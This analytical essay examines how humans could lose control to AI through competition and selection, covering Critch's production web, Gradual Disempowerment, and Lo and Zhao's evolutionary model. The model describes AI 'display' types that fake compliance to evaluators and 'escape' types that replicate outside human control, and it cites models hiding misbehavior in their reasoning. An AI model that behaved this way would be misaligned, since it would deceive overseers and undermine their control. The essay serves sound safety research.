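In another of his examples, wages rise, and every businessman says in a survey that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that already used less labor and more machinery now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up using less labor. The same could happen as AI gets cheaper. Even if no manager replaced anyone with AI, its share of the work could rise as firms that had always relied on it took business from the rest.

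Alchian believed that business people have some foresight. He first left it out of his argument to see how much would still hold, then added some back. In the fuller version, firms copy the visible habits of successful competitors, often without knowing which habits mattered, and sometimes invent something useful by copying badly. In this analogy, imitation corresponds to heredity, innovation to mutation, and profit to natural selection.

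According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, evolutionary economists praise it as a revival of their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defense of profit maximization. Mainstream economists read more into it than Alchian claimed. He stressed that the market can only select among things firms have tried, and he doubted that trial and error would lead them to the best option. He wrote that a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but may have to go down to reach the top of the mound.

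A standard criticism is that selection among firms needs something like heredity, which firms often lack. Whatever made a firm profitable has to persist as the firm grows. A company that prospered under a gifted manager may behave differently under the next one, and then its growth doesn't spread any particular habit. This is a serious problem for the theory of selection among ordinary firms, but probably a smaller one for AI, since a company can copy software exactly.

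### The production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, used a similar idea to describe how humanity could lose control without any one person or machine taking it. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

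His main story is about a "production web." Technology companies sell software that helps managers run their firms, and the managers find that it can do nearly all their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, until together they need nothing from companies outside the web. Goods become very cheap, so it is hard to prove harm in court. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. Eventually the companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

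Critch then retells the story with different actors taking the steps.

| Version | What changes |
|---|---|
| Management first | Firms automate their managers, then use the software to build tools that replace engineers |
| Engineering first | Firms automate their engineers, then use the software to build tools that replace managers |
| Banks adapt | Banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the business |
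| Autonomous organizations | Software organizations that trade in a digital currency make deals with human companies and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year |

All four versions end the same way. Critch makes the same point about war with a story in which two countries deter each other by threatening total retaliation. A false alarm can start the war whether a computer launches the weapons or human officers do so under standing orders.

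Competitive pressure keeps the production web on course. Critch calls this pressure a "control loop," although he declines to treat the whole process as an agent. If one company slows down, others take its customers. So making one company's AI safe, or shutting it down, may not be enough. People may also have to reduce the pressure, for example through agreements among competitors. Critch adds that some processes of this kind are useful, and he supports the idea of having private regulators compete to find good ways of managing AI risks.

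Critch chose the endings of his four stories, so the fact that they all end the same way doesn't show that the process is robust. His argument depends on whether holding back hurts firms and countries as much as he assumes. One reader, who admired the post, objected that in the stories, the economy makes the most efficient change nearly every time. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel.

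### Could a company with obedient AI compete?

Christiano, whose "whimper" has much in common with the production web, raised a different objection in the comments on the post. He argued that competition explains why companies produce a great deal, but not why their owners stop benefiting. He asked why any of these companies would try to maximize production if their AI systems were aligned, meaning that they did what the owners wanted. A company with aligned AI, he said, could automate just as fully, join the same trading network and produce just as efficiently, then pay the proceeds to its shareholders. Its AI would tell the board if it saw disaster coming, and if food ran short, it would work as hard to secure food as other systems worked to build factories.

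Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost a company very little. Companies that spend some of their income on human needs have less to reinvest, so they grow more slowly than companies that reinvest everything. But he estimated that someone who saved 95% of their income in an economy that saved 99% would lose only about half of their share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the saving rate, the loss is smaller, about a third.

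Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can gradually reduce it. In his example, a company's automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without these meetings. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board would prefer all the companies to slow down, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law can make harder. Each AI system has followed its instructions, but together the companies are doing something that none of the boards wanted.

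Christiano replied that a system which keeps the board happy day to day while drifting from what its members really want is a typical case of misaligned AI, so the two disagreed partly about what "misaligned" means. They also disagreed about how much speed and profit a company gives up by keeping its AI under close control. If it gives up very little, careful companies can stay competitive for a very long time, but if it gives up a lot, Alchian's argument applies and careful companies become rare even if most boards would like to be careful. Neither had data on this. Another commenter doubted that the leaders of powerful states, with honest AI advisers, would let the process run to the end.

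Critch also suggested that simple aims, such as producing more, help automated businesses in different countries cooperate, whereas human values are hard to put into a contract. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods with Chinese rivals, since a firm that did so would lose money and competitors would drive it out of business. That objection seems sound for direct rivals, but it doesn't rule out deals that benefit both sides.

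Even if Christiano is right, his reply applies only to the owners. Most people don't own much of any company, and they have had other ways of making the economy serve them.

### Why institutions have needed people

The best-known account of how people could lose those other ways is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems have also depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas, which created an incentive to keep people fed, educated and fairly content. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. If AI can do all of these things more cheaply, that dependence ends and deliberate steering weakens too.

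People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, so production largely follows their wishes. Kulveit and colleagues put labor's share of American output at around 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70% of output. If AI does the work, less money reaches workers, and without large-scale redistribution they have less influence over what companies produce. Strikes also become less effective. Early wage growth could be misleading, because in a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete.

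Something similar could happen to culture. Ideas compete to spread, and some spread by exploiting human weaknesses. But an idea that badly damaged its followers usually declined along with them, which limited the harm. AI systems that create and pass on ideas would weaken this limit. The closest existing example is a small one from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes turned into a moody, hostile character called Sydney. People shared its conversations, which ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in models from other companies.

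States have depended on people to pay taxes, run the administration and serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil. Oil states don't need to tax their citizens much and tend to be less responsive to them. The comparison is helpful, but oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory. They no longer work, yet governments look after them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that pensioners live in societies where most other people still work, pay taxes and could refuse to cooperate.

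Competition is a large part of why people would let themselves gradually lose control to AI. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials may fall behind its rivals. Employers must follow rules on wages, safety and social insurance when they hire people, but few comparable rules when they use AI. Young people may also stop learning skills they expect AI to take over, which would make AI more necessary.

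Using one of these systems to correct another can shift the problem rather than solve it. For instance, if the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, that would help people pay their bills, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. One system can also influence another for the worse, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

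This account fills the gap in Christiano's reply. People whose work nobody needs could lose their influence even if every AI system obeyed its owner perfectly. But Kulveit and colleagues support the account with historical comparisons and don't measure how much of what people get from institutions depends on being needed.

### A model in which helping people is insurance

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to study whether AI that needs people comes to serve them. No AI system in the model reasons about human welfare, and selection alone determines which behavior becomes common.

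The basic unit is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Instances that inherit the same behavior, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. Each cycle of training and deployment lasts between a few months and a year. During a cycle, an instance can spend everything it earns on making more copies, or spend part of its earnings on a service to people. Lo and Zhao call instances that only make copies self-directed and those that help people aligned, which here does not mean obeying an owner. A lineage's aligned share is the proportion of its instances that help people.

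In a normal cycle, helping people only slows a lineage down. But its instances also share weights and infrastructure, so now and then a single failure hits all of them. If people prefer to restore the instances that helped them, helping works like insurance. The model uses these symbols:

- p is the chance that a cycle brings such a shock.
- c is the cost of helping, as a fraction of an instance's earnings.
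- s is targeting accuracy, the chance that people restore an instance that helped. They restore a self-directed one with chance 1 − s. At s = 1 they never make a mistake, and at s = 0.5 they don't discriminate at all.
- r = 2s − 1 is the difference between those two chances.
- h_H is how many copies an instance gets after a shock if people restore it.
- h_A is how many copies it gets through the lineage's own efforts.

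If people give no rewards in normal times and s is above 0.5, selection favors this aligned share:

aligned share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

A negative result counts as 0 and a result above 1 counts as 1. If s is exactly 0.5, the share is 0.

With perfect targeting and no self-restoration, only the ratio p/c is left. The table shows where it comes from, using four lineages of 1,000 instances each, a cost of 5%, and one shock in fifty cycles. People restore one copy of each instance that helped. The table leaves out ordinary growth, which would multiply all four equally.

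| Aligned share | Remaining after each normal cycle | Remaining after the shock | Instances after 50 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 10% | 78 |
| 0.4 | 98% | 40% | 149 |
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 81 |

The purely selfish lineage does best until the shock wipes it out. The most helpful lineage survives the shock unharmed but gives up too much for that protection. The best share is p/c, which is 0.4 when p = 0.02 and c = 0.05.

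The other two terms in the formula reduce the value of the insurance. If targeting accuracy falls to 0.9, people sometimes restore selfish instances too, which subtracts 0.98 × 0.1/0.8, or about 0.12, from the share, leaving about 0.28. If the lineage can also restore itself a fifth as well as people can (h_A/h_H = 0.2), the share falls to about 0.03. At a ratio of 0.25, the share is zero. A lineage could therefore get most of its help from people after a shock and still gain nothing by helping them.

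AI systems' dependence on people is not enough by itself to make selection favor systems that help people. This makes the argument of Kulveit and colleagues more precise. A richer and more capable humanity might be able to support more AI systems, but every lineage would share that benefit, including those that had done nothing for people. Helping people gives a lineage an advantage only if people can tell which lineages helped them and withhold support from the rest. Strikes and tax revolts have worked in much the same way, with people withholding their labor or taxes.

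### What could strengthen or weaken the insurance

Rewards in normal times change the result a great deal. Suppose people also give the instances they favor a bonus equal to a fraction B of normal earnings. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favors full alignment whenever rB is at least c. With the numbers above and s = 0.9, a bonus of 6.25% would be enough, no matter how rare shocks were. The formula with no rewards therefore gives a rather pessimistic lower limit, since people routinely pay for useful AI services.

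However, selection can also destroy the conditions that make helping people worthwhile. If a lineage of AI systems can invest in its own repairs, it switches from helping people to repairing itself as soon as self-repair yields more protection for the same resources. Even if technology doesn't improve, a growing number of AI instances may have to share a fixed amount of human help, so each instance benefits less from it.

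People may also stop being selective about which AI systems they help. Judging the systems takes effort, but everyone benefits from the results, so people who leave the judging to others do better. Lo and Zhao treat this tendency as inherited, which is hard to take literally over a few generations, but people are still tempted to leave the work to others.

Lo and Zhao add an equation for the effect on people, in which aligned AI activity raises human population growth and self-directed activity lowers it. Some alignment may survive but be too little to keep the population from shrinking. If AI lineages can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population also weakens them, which keeps them from driving it to zero. If they can recover and keep growing fast enough without people, that protection is gone. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting point and different random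 shocks, 52% reached the level of alignment people needed within ten human generations. The model assumes that self-directed AI harms people rather than deriving this from how an economy works.

### Penalties and imperfect human control

People needn't wait for AI systems to fail before they use their influence. They also decide which systems to deploy and pay for. Lo and Zhao represent this control as a penalty π, the fraction of its new copies that an instance loses if evaluators judge it to be self-directed. The evaluators make mistakes with probability ε. Four types of AI compete:

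- The self-directed type ignores the penalty and keeps 1 − (1 − ε)π of its normal growth.
- The compliant type really helps people and keeps (1 − c)(1 − επ).
- The display type pays a cost to look helpful without being so.
- The escape type pays a cost to copy itself through channels that people don't control.

In Lo and Zhao's example, helping reduces growth by 10%, looking helpful by 15% and escaping by 20%, and evaluators are wrong 10% of the time. The table gives each type's growth as a fraction of its growth without these reductions or any penalties.

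| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Real compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 0.12 and 0.56. Selfishness does better if the penalty is weaker, and pretending to comply does better if it is stronger, because the penalty then falls too heavily on compliant instances that evaluators misjudge. If evaluators were wrong 30% of the time, with the other numbers unchanged, no penalty would work. Improving evaluation may therefore help more than increasing the penalty.

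The display type needs no intent to deceive, because the evaluators' verdict is a proxy and selection favors the easiest way to satisfy it. Lo and Zhao point to a real parallel in earlier research, where developers penalized reasoning models for misbehavior that showed in their written reasoning. Strong training pressure led the models to hide the misbehavior rather than stop.

People also have to keep control over which systems can multiply. Suppose they lose that control and their help no longer favors aligned systems. If alignment reduces a lineage's growth by 5% per AI cycle, and a human generation spans 50 cycles, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation.

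An appendix to the paper describes how people might give up control without deciding to. Keeping the ability to manage without AI puts people at a disadvantage, and it helps them only when AI fails badly. In the model, the share of people who keep that ability settles at the chance of such a failure divided by the size of the disadvantage. If the chance is 10% per human generation and the disadvantage is 30%, one person in three stays independent. More reliable AI lowers that share, which also reduces the penalty people can impose. Lo and Zhao note that this resembles gradual disempowerment.

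### How well today's AI systems fit the model

Some of the assumptions fit quite well. Copies of a model share weights and often data centers, so one fault can affect them all. To illustrate the scale, Lo and Zhao mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on a famous mathematics problem in September 2026. People still build and repair the hardware, which suggests that h_A/h_H is close to zero for now.

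Heredity fits less well. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage reinvests its earnings and passes on its behavior. Today the company receives the money and decides what the next AI model will be like. Like Boudry's breeders, the company can deliberately change an inherited trait, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real-world selection passes through AI developers, which their model leaves out. Selection among companies might fill part of that gap, but it would act on company decisions and not directly on the behavior of AI instances.

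In the model, instances in a lineage also act independently, so some help people while others don't. Copies of one chatbot are more likely to behave alike in similar situations. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all instances of a lineage do the same thing in each cycle. Selection then favors either full alignment or none. With the earlier numbers and no self-restoration, perfect targeting would favor full alignment instead of a share of 0.40. At an accuracy of 0.9, the share would be zero instead of 0.28, because helping gives a lineage an advantage only if accuracy is at least about 0.925.

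It is unclear how accurately people target their support today. They reward AI systems by paying for them and returning to them, but s measures whether that support goes to systems that *benefit* people, and evidence from user ratings gives reason to doubt that it always does. If people reward what pleases them, even a large B will do little to favor systems that benefit them.

Nobody has measured p, the most important number. Lo and Zhao say there is no record of events that match their definition of a shock, which is a shared failure that eliminates every instance that nobody restores. They also warn that the p/c limit depends on the assumed length of a cycle.

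A test of how much the unknown numbers matter used 400,000 combinations drawn from ranges meant to be illustrative. With no rewards in normal times and no self-restoration, selection favored enough alignment for human survival in 2.4% of the draws. With a reward of 20% of normal earnings, the figure was 36.4%. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not estimates of real-world probabilities.

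Finally, selection in the model can be very slow, although it works faster when one type has a large advantage. In three simulated cases that start when human control ends, the average aligned share typically took between 600 and 2,200 cycles to come close to its long-run level. Even if each cycle lasted only three months, that would be at least 150 years. Over that time, people in companies and governments would make many decisions that the model doesn't include.

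## Which parts of the process act on intentions

Lo and Zhao leave AI developers out of their model, but developers make plans all the time. This is a problem for the claim that people could lose control "without any agent's plan". An agent is, roughly, a system whose aims and picture of the world explain its behavior, and developers clearly fit that description. In the café example, people chose retention as the measure, ran the monthly test and decided which style to ship. The claim may still be true of the harm that followed, depending on which part of the process we look at.

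### The team, the company, the training and the market

Suppose the café company also trains its chatbot on thumbs-up ratings and has a product team that aims to raise retention. Rival companies do much the same.

An intention is a represented aim that explains why someone acts as they do. The product team had one, since it shipped the gushing style to meet the target. It also planned, since it chose that style because it expected the style to work.

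The company's intentions are harder to locate. They exist in budgets, targets and memos, such as the OpenAI memo that called for 5% more daily users, and they can remain after the people who wrote them down have left. The company's knowledge may also be spread across different people. A researcher may have found that flattered users make worse decisions, while the executive who approves the launch has never seen the study. Whether the company knew about the harm depends on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

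Training raises a score that people specified, but it makes no predictions about café owners or next month. The finished chatbot may flatter users simply because training strengthened that habit, without representing customer retention. Experiments are needed to determine whether some models also have aims of their own. The market has no identifiable aim. Customers want advice and investors want returns, and flattering chatbots spread as a side effect.

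Planning and selection happen at different levels of the same process. A commenter on Douglas's *Optimisation* illustrated this with an art contest. The organizer predicts that a contest will turn up good art, the contest selects among the entries, and the artists try to predict what will win. In the chatbot's case, the team predicts that an A/B test will find a better product, and the engineers guess which versions are likely to win it. If their guesses get good enough, the company ends up with a flattering chatbot because the engineers predicted it would win, and the test only confirms their prediction.

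### Wanting a harm, foreseeing it and failing to look

The team would *intend* the harm if it wanted cafés to fail, say because the company also bought up cheap leases. It would *foresee* the harm if its researchers had found that flattered owners sign bad leases and it shipped the gushing style anyway. It would *neglect* the harm if a few phone calls to former users would have revealed the problem and nobody made them. If no check available at the time could have found the problem, the team could not have foreseen the harm. One way to tell intending from foreseeing is to imagine that the harm never happens. A team that only foresaw it would be relieved, because it would still retain its users.

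The public evidence on this is better for social media than for chatbots. By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's review of court records. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI that month. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of their accusations, so far unproven, echo earlier ones against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

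New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued after a jury trial and a second trial before a judge, examines Meta's own records. Witnesses described an internal report showing that Meta knew as early as 2018 that features such as autoplay and endless scroll were "addictive-like". A May 2020 presentation had arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. According to the same presentation, the part of the brain responsible for judgment and foresight is still maturing in teenagers, which leaves them "very vulnerable". By August 2022, Meta's researchers were reporting that 18.3% of the teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviors associated with problematic use.

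The court found that Meta had knowingly designed its platforms to maximize engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. In the terms above, Meta intended the engagement and foresaw the harm. The court's findings about the design don't suggest that anyone at Meta wanted teenagers to suffer, and the company would presumably have welcomed the same engagement without the harm.

Meta could also have chosen a different measure. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that developers set the goals a recommendation algorithm uses to rank what people see. He said that Meta could have given more weight to safety and well-being, or asked users more often what they value. It could also have measured value over the long run, but he found that it commonly ran very short experiments. So some of Meta's staff were studying slow effects on teenagers while its product tests were too short to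 detect them.

Another of the court's examples shows how a harm can move from one category to another. Instagram's algorithms learn what interests each user and recommend more of it, and they did this for adults who were looking for children. In June 2019, internal tests found that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. Before those tests, this may have been a harm that nobody at Meta had thought of, or one that nobody had bothered to look for. Afterward, some employees knew about it, so Meta could no longer blame ignorance if the recommendations continued.

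The amount of harm the platforms caused is harder to establish than what Meta's staff believed. The court accepted that many things affect young people's mental health, that other companies share the responsibility, and that Meta's services are valuable to many people. It still found that Meta's platforms contributed significantly to a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers.

In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent and had acted with malice (Fortune, 2026). Under California law, malice can include willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety, so the jury could reach this verdict without finding that anyone wished to hurt the plaintiff.

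Documents from the New Mexico case also concern chatbots. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approved letting minors use AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions, according to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026). Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* adds that he opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. If both reports are right, he was warned of a harm he didn't want and rejected one way of preventing it. This evidence is weaker than the court's findings because the documents cited in the filing include nothing written by Zuckerberg, as a copy of the Reuters report on LexisNexis notes, and Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking.

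Boudry's comparison with dog breeding assumes that breeders who see a bad trait will try to get rid of it. Some of Meta's staff saw such a trait, yet the court found that the features still harm teenagers. The trait came with engagement, which the company wanted, much as flattery came with retention in the café example. In both cases, the harm arose "without any agent's plan", but the engagement that caused it was planned.

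### Three accounts of agency

Whether anything besides the people and their companies counts as an agent depends on the definition. The philosopher Daniel Dennett bases his on what helps us predict behavior. Taking the "intentional stance" toward something means treating it as having beliefs and desires and working out what it would rationally do. If this predicts its behavior well, and better than simpler descriptions do, Dennett is willing to say that it has those beliefs and desires. A chess program qualifies because an opponent can anticipate its moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by trying to trace its code. A lectern doesn't, because assuming that it wants to stay where it is adds nothing to what we already know.

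This standard is lenient, and the team and the company meet it easily. The training process may meet it too, since assuming that it is trying to raise the score is a good way to predict what sort of model it will produce. Even assuming that the market wants attention helps predict which products will grow. The chatbot meets the standard only partly. Assuming that it wants to please the café owner predicts its next reply quite well, but if it wanted to keep her as a user, it would warn her about the rent, because she will probably leave when her café fails. Another commenter on Douglas's post connected selection with Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension", which describes this chatbot well.

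*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents causally, as systems that would adapt their behavior if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Its simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, if it tries to go right, and 0.30 if it tries to go left.

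Now suppose someone puts the cheese in the left-hand square nine times out of ten, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. Either change alone reverses the two figures, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will head left. The mouse is an agent because it adapts in this way. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

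A thermostat on its own fails this test. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that in reinforcement learning, the training process counts as an agent but the finished policy generally doesn't, because it no longer changes.

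The same reasoning applies to the gushing chatbot. Suppose people tire of its praise and start giving it a thumbs-down. The finished chatbot will go on flattering them, but if the company trains a new version on the new ratings, the new version will flatter them less. On the causal definition, then, the training process is an agent that pursues users' approval, although it has no beliefs about them, and the finished chatbot is not an agent.

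Under the causal definition, it is less clear whether the chatbot is an agent than whether the thermostat is. A user can tell a chatbot that compliments annoy her, and it may stop giving them even though none of its parameters has changed. The chatbot has adapted to information about the effects of its actions if its policy is how it treats this particular user, but not if its policy is the fixed rule that turns any conversation into a reply. The first reading better fits an AI system that reads the results of its own actions and revises its approach, so the causal definition could count such a system as an agent without any retraining.

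Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables the analyst includes. If a diagram of the chatbot company leaves out retention, the thumbs-up that leads to it can look like the final aim. If the diagram leaves out a decision, the effects of that decision will look like decisions themselves. For example, an analyst who left out the team's choice of measure could treat the measure as the software's decision.

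The causal definition can also reveal aims that designers think they have removed. One proposal for safer recommendation systems was to score them on clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of on real clicks, so that the systems would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that such a model is usually built from past click data. If people's opinions responded differently to what they saw, that data would be different, and so would the predicted clicks and what the recommender learned to show. The recommender would therefore be adapting to how it influences people, which they interpret as influencing people in a goal-directed way. Training chatbots on a preference model built from user ratings may create a similar problem.

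A system can have an aim that none of its parts has. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" takes whatever action a "critic" rates highest, and the critic is trained only to make its ratings match the rewards that follow. Neither part has reward as its objective, but together they pursue it. A company could pursue retention in the same way if its analysts cared only about forecasting it accurately and its managers always shipped whatever had the best forecast.

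Critch, who invented the production web, is more reluctant to call such wholes agents. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch advises against using the word for processes like market competition, arguing that it would cause more confusion than it is worth. For readers who want to use it anyway, Critch informally defines it as a process that cuts across the boundaries of the agents it runs on and tends to keep going if someone interferes with one of them. Competition among chatbot companies would probably qualify, since it would continue if one of them closed. Critch thinks an outcome can be explained both by what many agents did and by competitive pressure, just as the human body can be described in terms of both chemistry and biology.

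Much of the dispute over whether an agent causes gradual loss of control is therefore about wording. One person may say that training has no goals and another that it pursues users' approval, even though both expect it to produce the same chatbots.

### What responds to a new measure, a warning or a correction

They would have a real disagreement if one of them expected the training process itself to respond to a warning. The table shows how each part of the café company's situation would ordinarily respond to three kinds of intervention.

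| Part | People change the measure | Someone warns of a future harm | Someone tries to correct the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Builds for the new measure | Can act before the harm shows up in the figures | Can help, object or stall |
| Company | Adjusts its targets, often slowly | Can act if the warning reaches someone with authority | Can comply, appeal or lobby |
| Training process | Produces different models in the next run | Carries on unless people change the data or the score | Stops when people stop it |
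| Finished chatbot | Stays the same until people replace or retrain it | May change its replies in that conversation | Goes out of service when people withdraw it |
| Market | Growth shifts to firms that do well on what customers now pay for | Changes only if customers, investors or managers act | Rivals may take the corrected firm's users |

The training process responds very well to a new metric. Narayanan testified that Meta's recommendation algorithms, which use the company's data to improve on whatever metric developers choose, now optimize for engaging content but could optimize for safety goals instead. This helps anyone who wants to correct them, but someone has to choose the new metric.

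Only people, or a system that can understand what they tell it, can respond to a warning about something that hasn't happened yet. This is an advantage of intentions over selection, but Meta's case shows that people also have to want to act on the warning, even when the current measure is good for business.

People can also resist correction in ways that a recommendation algorithm doesn't. DW reported that the New Mexico judge ordered Meta to make changes, including monthly limits on teenagers' use and oversight of its AI chatbots. According to PBS, the safeguards would cover only children in New Mexico and have no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal. Some critics of the gradual thesis argue that a lasting loss of control requires something that foresees correction and resists it. A company can do both, whether or not its AI systems can, though a single appeal falls far short of a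 lasting loss of control.

Market competition can also limit what a court is willing to order, even though no one appeals on the market's behalf. The New Mexico judge noted that American teenagers are more likely to use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram, and wrote that the court must reduce the harm without making Meta's platforms "non-competitive or unfeasible."

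## Whether people could still correct a process that nobody planned

If nothing in a process foresees a correction or works against it, people should be able to notice the harm and put it right, even if they do so late and with difficulty. Meta can appeal a court order, but a market or a habit of flattery has no such means of resisting correction. This is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people could suffer an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence without anyone planning it.

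The fullest defense of this view is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Tom Davidson, a researcher who also studies how people might use AI to stage coups. Davidson calls it rough notes, written after he had spent a couple of days on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. The notes are still very useful because he builds the best case he can against his own view, and several of the paper's authors answer him in the comments.

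### Why Davidson expects people to step in

Davidson suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss of control until later, because the process would take years, and in that time people would come to understand it better and have better AI to help them respond. A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, might become visible only when it was too late to stop, and someone would be pushing hard for it to succeed.

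Davidson also asks who would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. If their AI is aligned, they can ask a truthful adviser, more capable than any human, where their policies are heading. If they learn that they will lose their own power, they have a strong reason to make a deal with one another. Because they are few and interact repeatedly, anyone who breaks an agreement can expect the others to retaliate. He can't think of a concrete trade-off that would lead the American and Chinese presidents and the heads of the AI companies to give up control anyway.

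People would also still have money, even without wages. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If the systems do earn wages, Davidson expects competition to push their pay down to roughly the cost of the computing they run on, since companies can add AI workers quickly. Governments could tax anything above that. As customers, people would still decide which products and ideas succeed. He also expects a kind of selection to work in people's favor, because those whom AI products exploit will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who are flourishing.

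Davidson thinks the most distinctive version of gradual loss of control needs AI that is somewhat misaligned, good enough that people keep using it but too flawed to serve them well. He doubts that this state would last. Companies would have millions of AI systems working on alignment for years and thinking more than a hundred times faster than people. If the systems were decent researchers, each improvement would help with the next. If they sabotaged the research, the danger would come from AI that seeks power. He allows that systems might instead care only about their reward and do poor alignment research without sabotaging it. He thinks people would probably notice, but he isn't sure they would find a fix.

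He guesses that everyone losing control despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This ratio isn't based on a calculation, and it doesn't give the probability of any of these outcomes. Someone who put the more likely dangers at 30% would still put this one at 3%, which is not negligible.

Davidson's argument also applies to very few people. He finds the gradual story much more convincing as an account of how most people would lose power while owners and officials kept theirs. Nobody would have to plan the elite's rise, since in his version the elite lets markets and culture take their course. But a small group that had come to own nearly everything would have a great deal to defend, and it could foresee correction and resist it. For everyone else, the loss could be lasting even if no machine ever resisted correction.

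### Kings who kept their titles

Kulveit's view on whether the elite could lose control too depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks people could still lose control to AI that is aligned in the sense of doing what its developer wants and settling conflicts among those wishes tolerably well. But if "aligned" means doing what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, he accepts that gradual loss of control depends on misalignment.

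Kulveit thinks that leaders control less than they seem to and often serve their institutions more than they direct them. A government's AI has to be aligned to someone or something. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. If it serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions that they no longer make. Kulveit traces Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, back to bodies that collected customs in about the thirteenth century. The king then had a large say in what people paid, and he could spend the money. The authority still acts in the monarch's name, but the monarch now has very little say in what people pay or how the money is spent.

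Another commenter objected that English kings didn't lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power after seeing what happened to Louis XVI in France. The commenter therefore thought the example supports the traditional story of takeover by force, or at least by threat. The history seems to support this objection, since kings found out they had lost their old powers when they tried to use them and organized opponents stopped them.

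The same commenter also thought some aristocrats gave up power because they were sincerely persuaded to. Most of the best writers were commoners, and aristocrats read them. AI that produced most of what people read might persuade its readers in the same way. But Voltaire's aristocratic readers put up with his opinions because nobody equally witty was on their side. AI could make good writing so easy to produce that even a small pro-human group could publish material as engaging as its opponents'.

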